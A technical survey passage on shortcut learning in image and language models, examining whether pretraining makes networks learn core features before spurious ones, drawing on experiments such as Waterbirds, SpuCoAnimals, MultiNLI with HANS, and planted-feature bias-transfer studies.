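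In the Waterbirds comparison, the network learned only one of the two features from random weights, and the ImageNet weights supplied the other, so the comparison can't show that pretraining reversed their order. Joshi and colleagues raise a similar objection to the way researchers evaluate robust training methods. If a network starts from pretrained weights and ends up recognising birds, it is unclear whether the method produced that ability or only made the network rely more on what it had already learned.

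ImageNet includes dozens of labelled kinds of bird, so it already contains the core classes of Waterbirds. A network pretrained on photographs without birds might still have useful general features, such as detectors for shapes and textures, but neither Qiu and colleagues nor Joshi and colleagues tested one. Their results may apply only where the pretraining data already cover the new task.

Joshi and colleagues built a larger dataset, SpuCoAnimals, from 42,000 ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The shortcuts are land and water backgrounds for the birds, and indoor and outdoor scenes for the dogs. Each majority group is 20 times as large as the corresponding minority group. With standard training from random weights, an 18-layer ResNet correctly classified 86.3 percent of waterbirds on water but only 12.5 percent of waterbirds on land. With balanced batches,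 worst-group accuracy rose to between 41.1 and 49.1 percent, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four classes. The core feature was therefore at least partly learnable from random weights, but the network still relied mostly on the shortcut under standard training.

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) started from the weights of CLIP instead in a later version of the paper, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. CLIP is a model pretrained to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions. With standard training, worst-group accuracy on SpuCoAnimals was 39.0 percent, up from 9.5 percent in the earlier version. With group balancing, it was 69.9 percent. Some of the gain may be due to the larger network, which had 50 layers instead of 18, or to changes in tuning.

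The experiments use CLIP rather than a network pretrained on ImageNet because ImageNet may include the images in their datasets. This choice addresses the overlap in images but not in classes, since the internet captions used to train CLIP also mention ducks and terriers.

### Why low reliance does not settle the order

Learning order depends on which correlation is larger early in training, and the shortcut correlation can be the larger one even when it is low. Suppose the core correlation C is 0.1 and the shortcut correlation S is 0.2. The network then classifies 65 percent of majority images and 45 percent of minority images correctly. Its predictions follow the shortcut more than the core feature, although they don't follow either closely. An experiment would show that the order had reversed only if the core correlation were larger from the moment either feature first influenced the predictions.

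The two correlations cannot add up to more than 1, so the shortcut can be ahead only early in training, before the core correlation passes 0.5. But Qiu and colleagues took their measurements at the end of each epoch, and the first epoch included about 16 weight updates on Waterbirds and 78 on the Domino images. In the toy case with a frozen representation, a single update was enough to make every prediction follow the background. A lead that lasted ten updates would not appear in the per-epoch curves. It would also be of little use for finding minority examples, because training would have to stop partway through the first epoch.

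Elsewhere in the paper, Qiu and colleagues discuss the assumption that at some point in training the network follows the shortcut more than the core feature. They say this holds for popular datasets with very easy shortcuts, including Waterbirds and the Domino images. This is compatible with a low shortcut correlation when training starts from ImageNet weights if the shortcut's lead was small or brief, or if the remark mainly concerns random weights. The measurements they describe don't show which explanation is correct.

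Other evidence on Waterbirds is mixed. In Fazla and Hashemi's network, which also had ImageNet weights, the background scores settled first, which suggests that the network learned the background first. Sagawa and colleagues found 7.1 percent accuracy on the worst training group after one epoch. Learning the background first could explain this result, but so could class imbalance. A network that called every bird a landbird would have C = 0 and S = 0 and still get 0 percent accuracy on waterbirds on land. Qiu and colleagues give errors on waterbirds extra weight, which should reduce the tendency to predict landbirds.

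Decodability does not show which feature was learned first either. After training on Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer once for each feature and obtained a correlation of 0.834 for the bird and 0.826 for the background, or about 92 and 91 percent accuracy. The starting weights were almost certainly pretrained, since training from random weights does not produce a network that recognises the birds. Both features were about equally easy to read from the final representation, so the low shortcut correlation cannot mean that pretraining or fine-tuning had removed the background from it.

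Qiu and colleagues also plotted training from random and pretrained weights on other benchmarks. They describe the training curves for real datasets such as MultiNLI and CivilComments as varied and not fully understood. They note that the core feature and the shortcut are hard to separate in these datasets because, for example, deleting a negation word can change what a sentence means. The evidence that pretraining keeps the shortcut correlation low therefore comes mainly from two artificial image datasets and one architecture.

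### A shortcut that comes first despite pretraining

Joshi and colleagues argue in the later version of their paper that the standard benchmarks are too narrow. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut is simple and networks learn it very early in training. To test other cases, they built SpuCoSun, in which the label is the type of place in a photograph (recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure) and the shortcut is an object added by an image generator. In one version, each type of place has a single kind of object, such as golf balls for recreational places. In the other, each has three, such as golf balls, tennis balls and basketballs. They expected the more varied shortcut to take longer to learn, and their training curves showed that it did.

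Joshi and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 learned both versions of the shortcut faster than the type of place, even though the network started with pretrained CLIP weights. The object agreed with the label in 98.5 percent of the training images, so a rule based only on the object would have an average accuracy of 98.5 percent and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

| Shortcut in SpuCoSun | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Average accuracy, standard training |
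|---|---|---|
| One kind of object (learned quickly) | 21.9% | 96.7% |
| Three kinds of object (learned more slowly) | 29.3% | 96.0% |

This result is a clear exception to any rule that pretrained networks learn the core feature first. One likely reason is that pretraining helped with the shortcut as well as the core feature, since CLIP's pretraining data contain many captioned pictures of golf balls and watermelons. The correlation is also stronger than in Waterbirds. But Joshi and colleagues did not train a matching network from random weights, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether CLIP weights brought the two features closer together.

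Joshi and colleagues also found that when a network cannot learn the shortcut quickly, its predictions rely partly on the core feature even early in training. This resembles the staircase functions. Pretraining could also produce this early reliance by making some of the core feature available from the beginning.

### Worst-group accuracy during long fine-tuning

The networks compared so far were mostly ResNets. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned a newer image network, ConvNeXt-V2, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. They trained until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, which on CelebA took about three times as many updates as usual. The experiments therefore show what happens to minority groups later in fine-tuning, but they do not isolate the effect of the starting weights, because all the networks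 were pretrained.

LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on test data can get worse as training continues, not better as Just Train Twice assumes. On CelebA and CivilComments it fell sharply, and whether it did so depended on how they corrected for unequal class sizes. In CelebA there are 5.71 people without blond hair for each blond person, and in CivilComments 7.85 non-toxic comments for each toxic one. LaBonte and colleagues compared three corrections:

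- **Subsetting** discards examples from the larger class until the classes are equally large.
- **Upsampling** keeps all the data but draws examples of the smaller class more often.
- **Upweighting** multiplies the loss on the smaller class.

The collapse occurred with upsampling and upweighting, and eventually left worst-group accuracy no better than with no correction. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfit the minority group within the smaller class, such as the 1,387 blond men in CelebA. The sampling rates make this plausible. Upsampling and subsetting both raise the share of blond men in an average batch to about 2.9 percent. Subsetting does this while showing all the remaining images equally often, but upsampling shows each image of a blond man 5.71 times as often as any given image of a person without blond hair, so the network can memorise the individual pictures.

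Subsetting lowers worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds because it removes most of a small minority group in the larger class, landbirds. Cutting that class to the size of the waterbird class leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. In CelebA, the larger class has no small minority group, so subsetting discards little that matters.

To avoid both problems, LaBonte and colleagues discarded part of the larger class, then upsampled the smaller one until the classes were equal in size. This method gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CivilComments. It reached 81.1 percent on Waterbirds, with twice as many landbirds as waterbirds left after discarding, and 77.6 percent on CivilComments, with a ratio of three to one. On CelebA, subsetting without upsampling was best, at 74.1 percent.

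The curves show that the timing of minority errors in fine-tuning depends partly on class balance. Two researchers with the same pretrained weights and the same data could see worst-group accuracy move in opposite directions if they balanced the classes differently. A fall in worst-group accuracy does not show that a pretrained network learned the core feature first and the shortcut afterwards. By the end of these runs, the networks classified nearly all the training images correctly, including the minority ones, so the fall reflects a failure to generalise from memorised examples. The curves also do not measure the core and shortcut correlations separately.

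### Larger pretrained models

Larger pretrained models might do better on minority groups if better pretrained features make the core feature easier to use. LaBonte and colleagues tested six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and five of BERT, from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable class correction, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain reached 12 percentage points among models that fitted every training example and 40 points among those that did not. Without a correction, or with the wrong one, larger models did no better or did worse, with the largest drop on CivilComments.

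LaBonte and colleagues give no full explanation, but their account of the collapse suggests one. A larger model has more capacity to memorise the few minority examples that upsampling repeats, so it can fit them without learning a feature that would work on new ones. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy declined slightly once the models were large enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds and CelebA it kept improving as models grew well beyond that point, so memorisation cannot fully explain the results. None of the BERT models fitted MultiNLI completely, and worst-group accuracy there rose greatly with model size.

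The architecture matters too. LaBonte and colleagues added class balancing to an earlier study that had scaled up pretrained ResNets without it. With balancing, larger ResNets did much better on Waterbirds, whether the whole network was trained or only its last layer. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size. Larger ResNets gained no more from it than smaller ones, though larger ConvNeXt-V2 models did improve.

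Larger ResNets did better on Waterbirds when only the last layer was trained. Of these scaling experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the pretrained features, because training could not change them. The result suggests that larger ResNets start with representations in which the bird is easier to use. But the models' representations may also differ in size, and a last layer with more inputs can fit more training examples regardless of how good those inputs are.

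## Fine-tuning experiments with language models

The image experiments mostly compare random weights with one set of pretrained weights. With language models, researchers have also varied the amount of pretraining and generated training sentences to control both the core feature and the shortcut. In these experiments, more pretraining makes a fine-tuned model more likely to follow a grammatical feature rather than a surface feature, such as the presence of a particular word. But on harder tasks, pretrained models still learn easy shortcuts early in fine-tuning. Their later performance on examples that break the shortcut depends largely on whether the training data contain enough counterexamples.

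### Training labels that fit two rules

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 classification tasks whose training labels fit two rules equally well. One rule uses a linguistic feature and the other a surface feature. In one task, every training sentence with label 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contains the word "the", while sentences with label 0 have neither. Simplified sentences show the design:

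| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Label | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man who sang was washing the car | Yes | Yes | 1 | Training |
| A man who was singing washed some car | No | No | 0 | Training |
| A man who sang was washing some car | Yes | No | 1 | Test |
| A man who was singing washed the car | No | Yes | 0 | Test |

A classifier that responds only to "the" gets every training sentence right and every test sentence wrong. In the terms used so far, the training set has λ = 1 and no minority groups, and the test set consists entirely of minority groups. Both rules fit the training labels equally well, so the test results show which one the model tends to learn.

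Warstadt and colleagues score this tendency with the Matthews correlation between the model's predictions and the linguistic labels on the test set. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always follows the surface feature. If the two labels are equally common and errors are split evenly between them, the score equals C − S, the core correlation minus the shortcut correlation.

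The 20 tasks pair each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. The linguistic features are an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, a main verb in the "-ing" form, and the control construction (as in "Sue is eager to sleep", where Sue is the one who would sleep). The surface features are sentence length, title case, the presence of "the", "the" as the first word, and "the" before "a". As controls, nine more tasks test whether a model can learn each feature when no other feature competes with it. Test sentences come from different templates than training sentences, so a model can't succeed by memorising sentence patterns.

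### More pretraining shifts the preference

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a language model closely based on BERT. They trained three models each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of text from Wikipedia and self-published books. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned each of the 13 models 267 times, with different tasks and learning rates.

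In some runs, 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the 10,000 training sentences (10, 30 or 100 sentences) were replaced with minority examples, in which the two features conflict and the label follows the linguistic one.

| Pretraining text | Rule adopted with no minority examples | Share of minority examples at which the linguistic rule starts to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | Surface | More than 1% |
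| 10 million words | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Mixed, leaning linguistic | Already under way at 0% |

Almost all the models did nearly perfectly on the control tasks, except that those pretrained on less than 100 million words learned the adjective and control-construction features poorly. A model pretrained on 10 million words could therefore learn to classify sentences by the form of the main verb, but usually didn't when a surface feature also fitted the labels. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features from little text but need far more before they prefer those features in fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning can change the representation, the control tasks show that a model can learn a feature easily, but not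 that a linear classifier could decode it from the pretrained representation.

The results also depended on the pair of features. Most models relied on the linguistic feature more than on sentence length, without any minority sentences. Title-style capitalisation was much harder to overcome. When it competed with irregular verbs, models with 100 million or 1 billion words of pretraining needed 100 minority sentences to rely on the linguistic feature consistently, and RoBERTa-base needed 10. When the competing feature was the presence of "the", RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually relied on the linguistic feature without minority sentences.

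The models differ in more than the amount of pretraining text. RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on news and web pages, and the models pretrained on 1 million words were smaller than the rest. Still, the number of minority examples needed tended to fall as pretraining increased from 1 million to 1 billion words, a range over which the text sources stayed the same.

*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) suggests one reason why pretraining might protect against single-word shortcuts. When the shortcut word is hidden during pretraining, a model like BERT has to predict it from the surrounding words, so the prediction can carry information about the label without depending on the shortcut word. The paper acknowledges two gaps in this argument. Predictions for other positions can depend on the shortcut word and may be more informative about the label. Fine-tuning also normally uses sentences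 with no words hidden, and the paper only conjectures that the same protection applies there.

Warstadt and colleagues tested the models after five epochs, or about 3,100 weight updates, so their scores don't show which feature the models learned first. In Fazla and Hashemi's kernel model, the core feature leads from the start if its strength divided by the shortcut's exceeds 2λ − 1, where λ is the fraction of examples in which the shortcut matches the label. Adding ten sentences that contradict the shortcut to 10,000 that fit it lowers this threshold only from 1 to 0.998, which would hardly affect the first updates. If the ten sentences change the final rule, they probably do so later, when the model already fits the others and the ten supply a larger share of the gradient. A model that ends up following the verb may therefore have followed the capital letters first.

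### Extractability and counterexamples

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict how many counterexamples a model needs before it stops relying on a shortcut. Other researchers had shown that a classifier can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90 percent accuracy. Lovering, Jha and colleagues wanted to explain why BERT, after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, still treats "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences contain the same words.

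Lovering and colleagues propose that whether a model uses a feature depends on the evidence in the fine-tuning data and on the feature's extractability, meaning how easily a classifier can learn to detect it from the pretrained model. They measure extractability by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to someone who already has the sentences. The sender divides the data into blocks. For a feature that is either present or absent, the first block takes one bit per sentence. The sender and receiver then train the same classifier on the blocks already sent and use its predictions to compress the next one. If the classifier gives the correct value a probability of p, sending that value takes −log₂ p bits.

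Suppose 1,000 sentences are split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600. For feature A, the classifier gives the correct value a probability of 0.9 after the first block and 0.99 after the second. For feature B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.99.

- Feature A costs 100 + 300 × 0.152 + 600 × 0.0145 = 154 bits.
- Feature B costs 100 + 300 × 0.737 + 600 × 0.0145 = 330 bits.

The classifier ends up detecting both features equally well, but B has more than twice the description length because the classifier needed more examples to learn it. As *What they do when in doubt* (2020) points out, description length therefore also measures how quickly a model finds a regularity. This makes it more useful than final decodability for studying learning order. It is also close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability.

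Lovering and colleagues compare the two features by dividing the description length of the shortcut by that of the core feature. A ratio above 1 means that the core feature is easier to extract. They predicted that the model would need fewer counterexamples when the ratio was higher. Counterexamples here are sentences with the shortcut but not the core feature. The training data never contained sentences with the core feature but not the shortcut, so one of the two minority groups was always missing.

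The first experiment used a small network trained from random weights on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network learned the right rule once 0.1 percent of the training sequences were counterexamples. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network failed even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

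They then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the core feature was subject-verb agreement, and the shortcut was a singular noun before the verb. For each pair they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model classified the test sentences almost perfectly. The rank correlation between this share and the extractability ratio was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models used it even without counterexamples.

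These correlations are strong for BERT, but they don't fully separate the effects of the two features. For RoBERTa, the shortcut's description length alone correlated with the required share almost as strongly (−0.73) as the ratio did. The predictor is also close to the outcome, because Lovering and colleagues computed description length by fine-tuning the whole model to detect one feature at a time. Their result is roughly that a model tends to use the feature it would learn fastest in isolation. They note that they haven't shown causation. One could test for it by making a feature more extractable, for example by training the model on another task first, and checking whether the fine-tuned model then relies on that feature more.

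### The same test with reinforcement learning

The experiments so far used labelled examples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to a model that learns from rewards. The researchers gave GPT-2 the beginnings of film reviews and had it continue them. A second model scored how positive each text was. GPT-2 received a higher reward for positive text if the prompt contained the core feature, and for negative text if it didn't. In one task, the core feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating.

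Without counterexamples in the training prompts, GPT-2 received a higher reward on prompts where the features conflicted if the core feature was relatively easy to extract. It needed more counterexamples when the core feature was harder to extract. To receive a high reward on prompts with only the shortcut, it needed 1 percent counterexamples in one task, 5 percent in the rating task and 50 percent in a task that involved counting spaces.

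However, the right response to a prompt with only the shortcut is negative text, so a model that always writes negative text also gets a high reward on these prompts. This seems to have happened in the space-counting task. When half the training prompts were counterexamples, only a quarter contained the core feature, and the reward fell sharply on prompts with both features. Training included no prompts with the core feature alone. More counterexamples improved results on such prompts in the rating task, but didn't reliably do so in most other tasks.

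The experiments support a link between extractability and feature use, but many counterexamples of one kind don't guarantee that the model learns the intended rule. Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which GPT-2 did poorly on prompts with neither feature, and they tested only one shortcut at a time.

### Shortcuts that BERT learns early

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, ran the most direct of these tests of learning order by tracking BERT's predictions during fine-tuning. They assigned a different digit to each of the three labels and added a digit to the second sentence in 30 percent of the MultiNLI training pairs. The added digit matched the pair's true label 90, 80, 70 or 60 percent of the time, depending on the version of the data. They then tested BERT on one set of pairs in which every digit matched the true label and another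 in which every digit was wrong.

Within the first 10,000 training steps, BERT's accuracy reached 100 percent when the digit indicated the correct label and fell to almost zero when it indicated the wrong one. BERT was relying almost completely on the digit, although 70 percent of the training pairs had no digit. The effect was clearest when the digit was most reliable. Pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns the core feature first. But Utama and colleagues didn't run the same test from random weights, so we can't tell from their curves whether pretraining shortened the shortcut phase.

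A digit at the start of a sentence is an unusually easy shortcut. To see whether shortcuts already in MultiNLI have a similar effect, Utama and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of BERT for three epochs on 2,000 pairs each. They divided the evaluation data according to whether a simple model using only a known shortcut gave the right answer. One copy failed to train properly. The accuracies of the others were:

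| Simple model used to divide the data | BERT accuracy where it is right | BERT accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between the sentences | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| Second sentence only | 72–77% | 48–50% |

BERT did much better where the shortcut worked, but it still did better than chance (33 percent) where the shortcut failed. If it had followed either simple model completely, its accuracy there (the right-hand column) would have been zero. Some of the gap may come from the pairs that a simple model gets right being easier for other reasons. So with the natural shortcuts, there was less sign of a phase in which the shortcut determined nearly all the predictions.

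Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, also report that shortcuts come first, but their evidence is weaker. They scored the association between each word w and label y with

p(w, y) · log(p(y|w) / p(y)),

which is large for words that are both frequent and predictive. They treated the top 5 percent of words as likely shortcuts. In a quarter of the MultiNLI training pairs, the word that most influenced BERT's prediction was in this group. They don't compare this with the share expected by chance, which could be considerable, because the group includes many of the most common words and punctuation marks.

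Du and colleagues studied learning order by dividing the training pairs into a shortcut half and a hard half. Training on the shortcut half first raised validation accuracy quickly, and switching to the hard half then lowered it. They conclude that models learn shortcut examples first when the order is random. But their criterion for a shortcut example depends partly on whether the model's prediction and the words it relies on stay the same from the end of the first epoch to the end of training, so examples learned early are likely to count as shortcut examples. They also state that they kept BERT's weights fixed during the first epoch, the epoch their learning curves cover. Under those settings, the curves show a randomly initialized classifier learning from frozen features.

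Another of their experiments gives a clearer result, though it concerns the end of training. They added a rare type of quotation mark to 10 percent of the training pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, and to no others. After training, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, predicted that the second sentence followed from the first in every test pair with the mark, whatever the sentences meant. Pretraining did not prevent the model from relying on this shortcut, which had no counterexamples in the training data.

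### A few hundred counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, examined how much pretrained models depend on counterexamples. They compared BERT trained from random weights with several pretrained models on two tasks. The first was MultiNLI, where the shortcut was word overlap. They tested it with HANS, a set of sentence pairs with shared words. The overlap suggests that the first sentence implies the second, but this is false for half the pairs. The second task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They tested it with PAWS, which contains pairs of questions with the same words in a different order.

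| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora questions | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large, pretrained | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base, pretrained | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large, pretrained | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining helped on HANS, and larger models pretrained on more text did better still, but pretraining made little difference on PAWS. Tu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data and found 727 counterexamples among MultiNLI's approximately 393,000 pairs. In these counterexamples, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second doesn't follow from it. The Quora data contained 247 comparable counterexamples.

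They then removed non-entailment pairs from MultiNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4 percent of the training data, most pretrained models did no better on HANS than guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. This is good evidence that the pretrained models' advantage on HANS came from learning more from the counterexamples, not from avoiding the shortcut by default. They removed about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap, so pairs with partial overlap must also have helped.

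The difference between HANS and PAWS fits the extractability account. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on similar amounts of data from each test set, all the models quickly reached 100 percent accuracy on HANS. On PAWS they improved slowly and had difficulty reaching 90 percent, even with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are about twice as long and have more complex grammar. If thousands of examples are barely enough to learn the distinction, 247 counterexamples among 364,000 question pairs would teach a model little about it.

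Counterexamples also took longer to learn. BERT's average accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off by about the fifth epoch, but its accuracy on evaluation pairs with high word overlap and no entailment kept improving until about the tenth. LaBonte and colleagues saw the opposite, a collapse, in long fine-tuning on CivilComments, where they had corrected for very unequal classes, whereas MultiNLI's three labels are about equally common. Minority examples therefore lag behind in a pretrained model, but this doesn't show that the model started by following the shortcut, since harder examples can also take longer to learn.

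HANS probably exaggerates how much these models rely on word overlap. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested fine-tuned models on HANS and on MultiNLI pairs with high overlap. When the second sentence didn't follow from the first, BERT-base was right on 12.9 percent of the HANS pairs but 82.5 percent of the MultiNLI pairs. For RoBERTa-large, the figures were 56.2 and 93.6 percent. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passives, so some errors may come from unfamiliar grammar. Pretraining may likewise raise HANS scores partly by improving models' knowledge of grammar.

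Test sets from other sources can also fail to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) measured reliance on seven shortcuts in question answering by comparing a model's accuracy on examples where each shortcut helps and where it doesn't. It found that a model could do better on other datasets while relying more on a shortcut, apparently because the datasets had shortcuts in common.

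### Why the results differ

RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word "the" even though the word predicted every training label, but BERT relied on a digit that sometimes indicated the wrong label. These findings may be compatible, because the tasks differ in how hard the core feature is to learn, how many counterexamples there are, and when the measurements were taken.

| Experiment | Shortcut | Core feature | Counterexamples in training | Finding |
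|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warstadt and colleagues, RoBERTa-base | The word "the" | A grammatical feature, such as the form of the main verb | None | Usually follows grammar at the end |
| Utama and colleagues, BERT | A digit | Relation between two sentences | 3% of all pairs (at 90% reliability) | Follows the digit early in training |
| Du and colleagues, DistilBERT | A rare quotation mark | Relation between two sentences | None | Follows the mark at the end |
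| Tu and colleagues, BERT and RoBERTa | Word overlap | Relation between two sentences | 727 with complete overlap | Partly overcomes the shortcut, over many epochs |

The shortcuts alone probably don't explain the difference, because "the", a digit and a quotation mark are all easy to detect. The core features differ more in difficulty. Most of the RoBERTa models learned the grammatical features almost perfectly when nothing competed with them. But deciding whether one sentence follows from another requires grammar, word meanings and general knowledge, and BERT-base reached only about 84 percent accuracy on MultiNLI after full fine-tuning. Warstadt and colleagues expect that preferring such complex features takes more pretraining than preferring the ones they tested.

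Differences in extractability can therefore explain most of the apparent conflict, although these studies didn't compute description lengths for MultiNLI's own features. If this explanation is right, pretraining reverses the learning order only when it makes the core feature easier to learn than the shortcut. That seems possible when a verb form competes with "the", but much less likely when sentence meaning competes with a digit.

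### Adapters and newer models

These models are small by current standards (BERT-base has 110 million parameters), so their 2020 accuracies are weak evidence of how well today's language models would do on the same tests. The trend with more pretraining is more informative, but it doesn't hold for every shortcut, as the PAWS results show. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes shortcut learning as a concern for larger language models and proposes removing selected neurons during fine-tuning.

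Many researchers now fine-tune with adapters such as LoRA instead of updating all the weights. LoRA keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning may fail to bring out a feature that pretraining left hard to extract. A low-rank correction could make this failure more likely because it has less freedom to build new features.

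*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the fine-tuning method can affect which examples a model learns. It compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on MultiNLI and a similar dataset. Models learned more slowly on pairs whose labels human annotators had disagreed about. With LoRA, the loss on these disputed pairs rose during training in all four BERT-type models, while full fine-tuning reduced it. In the kernel model, rising loss on minority examples is a sign that the model is learning the shortcut first. But disputed pairs aren't the same as minority examples, and their loss may rise simply because they have no clear right answer.

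*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the idea of competing features to LoRA directly. It splits the gradient from each training example into two parts,

gᵢ = gᵢˢ + gᵢᵀ,

where gᵢˢ pushes the model towards the shortcut and gᵢᵀ contains everything else, including the push towards the task. The paper presents this split as an assumption. It resembles the separate strengths in the kernel model, and it is most plausible when the shortcut has nothing to do with the task, as with a digit or a writing style. It is harder to justify when the shortcut word also helps to determine the right label.

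### Why negation and identity terms are harder to separate

Removing a negation word often changes the right answer in MultiNLI, whereas replacing a lake with a forest in Waterbirds doesn't change the kind of bird. If the first sentence of a MultiNLI pair is "The shop is open" and the second is "The shop is not open", removing "not" removes the contradiction. If the first sentence is instead "The shop is closed", the same "not" makes the second sentence follow from it.

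Joshi, Pan and He describe this difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. Both are low for an irrelevant shortcut, such as the director's name in a film review. A negation word has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, so a good classifier has to use it together with the rest of the sentence.

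A shortcut can be part of the correct rule, which complicates what it means to learn one before the other. In the staircase functions that Qiu and colleagues studied, the first entry x₁ is a simple rule that works on most inputs and also a part of the full function. Similarly, a model that first learns to associate "not" with contradiction has learned a shortcut, but it has also started to detect a word it will need for the correct rule.

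Negation also complicates the measurement of shortcut use. If the labels are "contradiction" and "not a contradiction" and the groups are equally large, a perfect classifier has a shortcut correlation of zero, although it uses the negation word in many of its decisions. A low shortcut correlation therefore can't show that a model ignores negation, and a model that did ignore it would make mistakes. Joshi, Pan and He found that removing such a feature from a model's representation significantly reduced its performance.

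The work on negation and word overlap did not study the identity terms in CivilComments, but its definitions suggest that these terms are a mixed case. In a neutral comment about a religious festival, replacing one religion with another leaves the comment neutral, so the term is irrelevant to the label. In a comment that calls all members of a religion criminals, the religion is part of what makes the comment abusive, and removing the term could change the label. The yes-or-no attribute that marks whether a comment mentions an identity has the same value in both cases. Early reliance on identity terms in CivilComments could therefore be partly a shortcut and partly a first step towards recognising abuse.

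## When pretraining makes the shortcut easier to learn

Pretraining strengthens the features that help with the pretraining task, and one of these may be the shortcut in a later task. A network can also remain sensitive to a feature from the pretraining data that never appears in the fine-tuning data. When researchers plant such a feature, its influence reliably survives if the representation stays frozen. If fine-tuning updates the whole network, the influence is weaker and sometimes disappears. Researchers auditing existing models have found many other shortcuts, but they usually can't tell whether pretraining caused them. None of these studies tracks which feature a network learns first.

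### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a yellow square to some of the pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog classes and left the labels unchanged. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on these images, then adapted it to other datasets that contained no yellow squares. For comparison, they adapted a network pretrained on ordinary ImageNet to the same datasets. These ranged from about 2,000 training images of flowers to about 76,000 of food.

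They then added the square to test images and measured how often it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. If a network classifies 900 images correctly and the square makes it misclassify 180 of them, the rate is 20 percent. They needed the comparison network because a square can cause errors just by covering part of a picture.

| Fine-tuning data | Only the last layer trained | Whole network trained |
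|---|---|---|
| No squares | The square causes more errors than in the comparison network | The same, but the effect is smaller |
| Squares spread evenly over all classes | Some of the effect remains | The effect disappears |

The result for frozen features also held for other architectures. With full fine-tuning, all the other architectures relied less on the square than the 18-layer ResNet, so the fine-tuning evidence depends heavily on that one small network.

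Salman and colleagues also varied the share of dog pictures with a square. A larger share made the original ImageNet network more sensitive to the squares, but after fine-tuning there was no clear trend, and even a small share had an effect. The strength of a correlation in the pretraining data may therefore be a poor predictor of how strongly a fine-tuned network inherits it.

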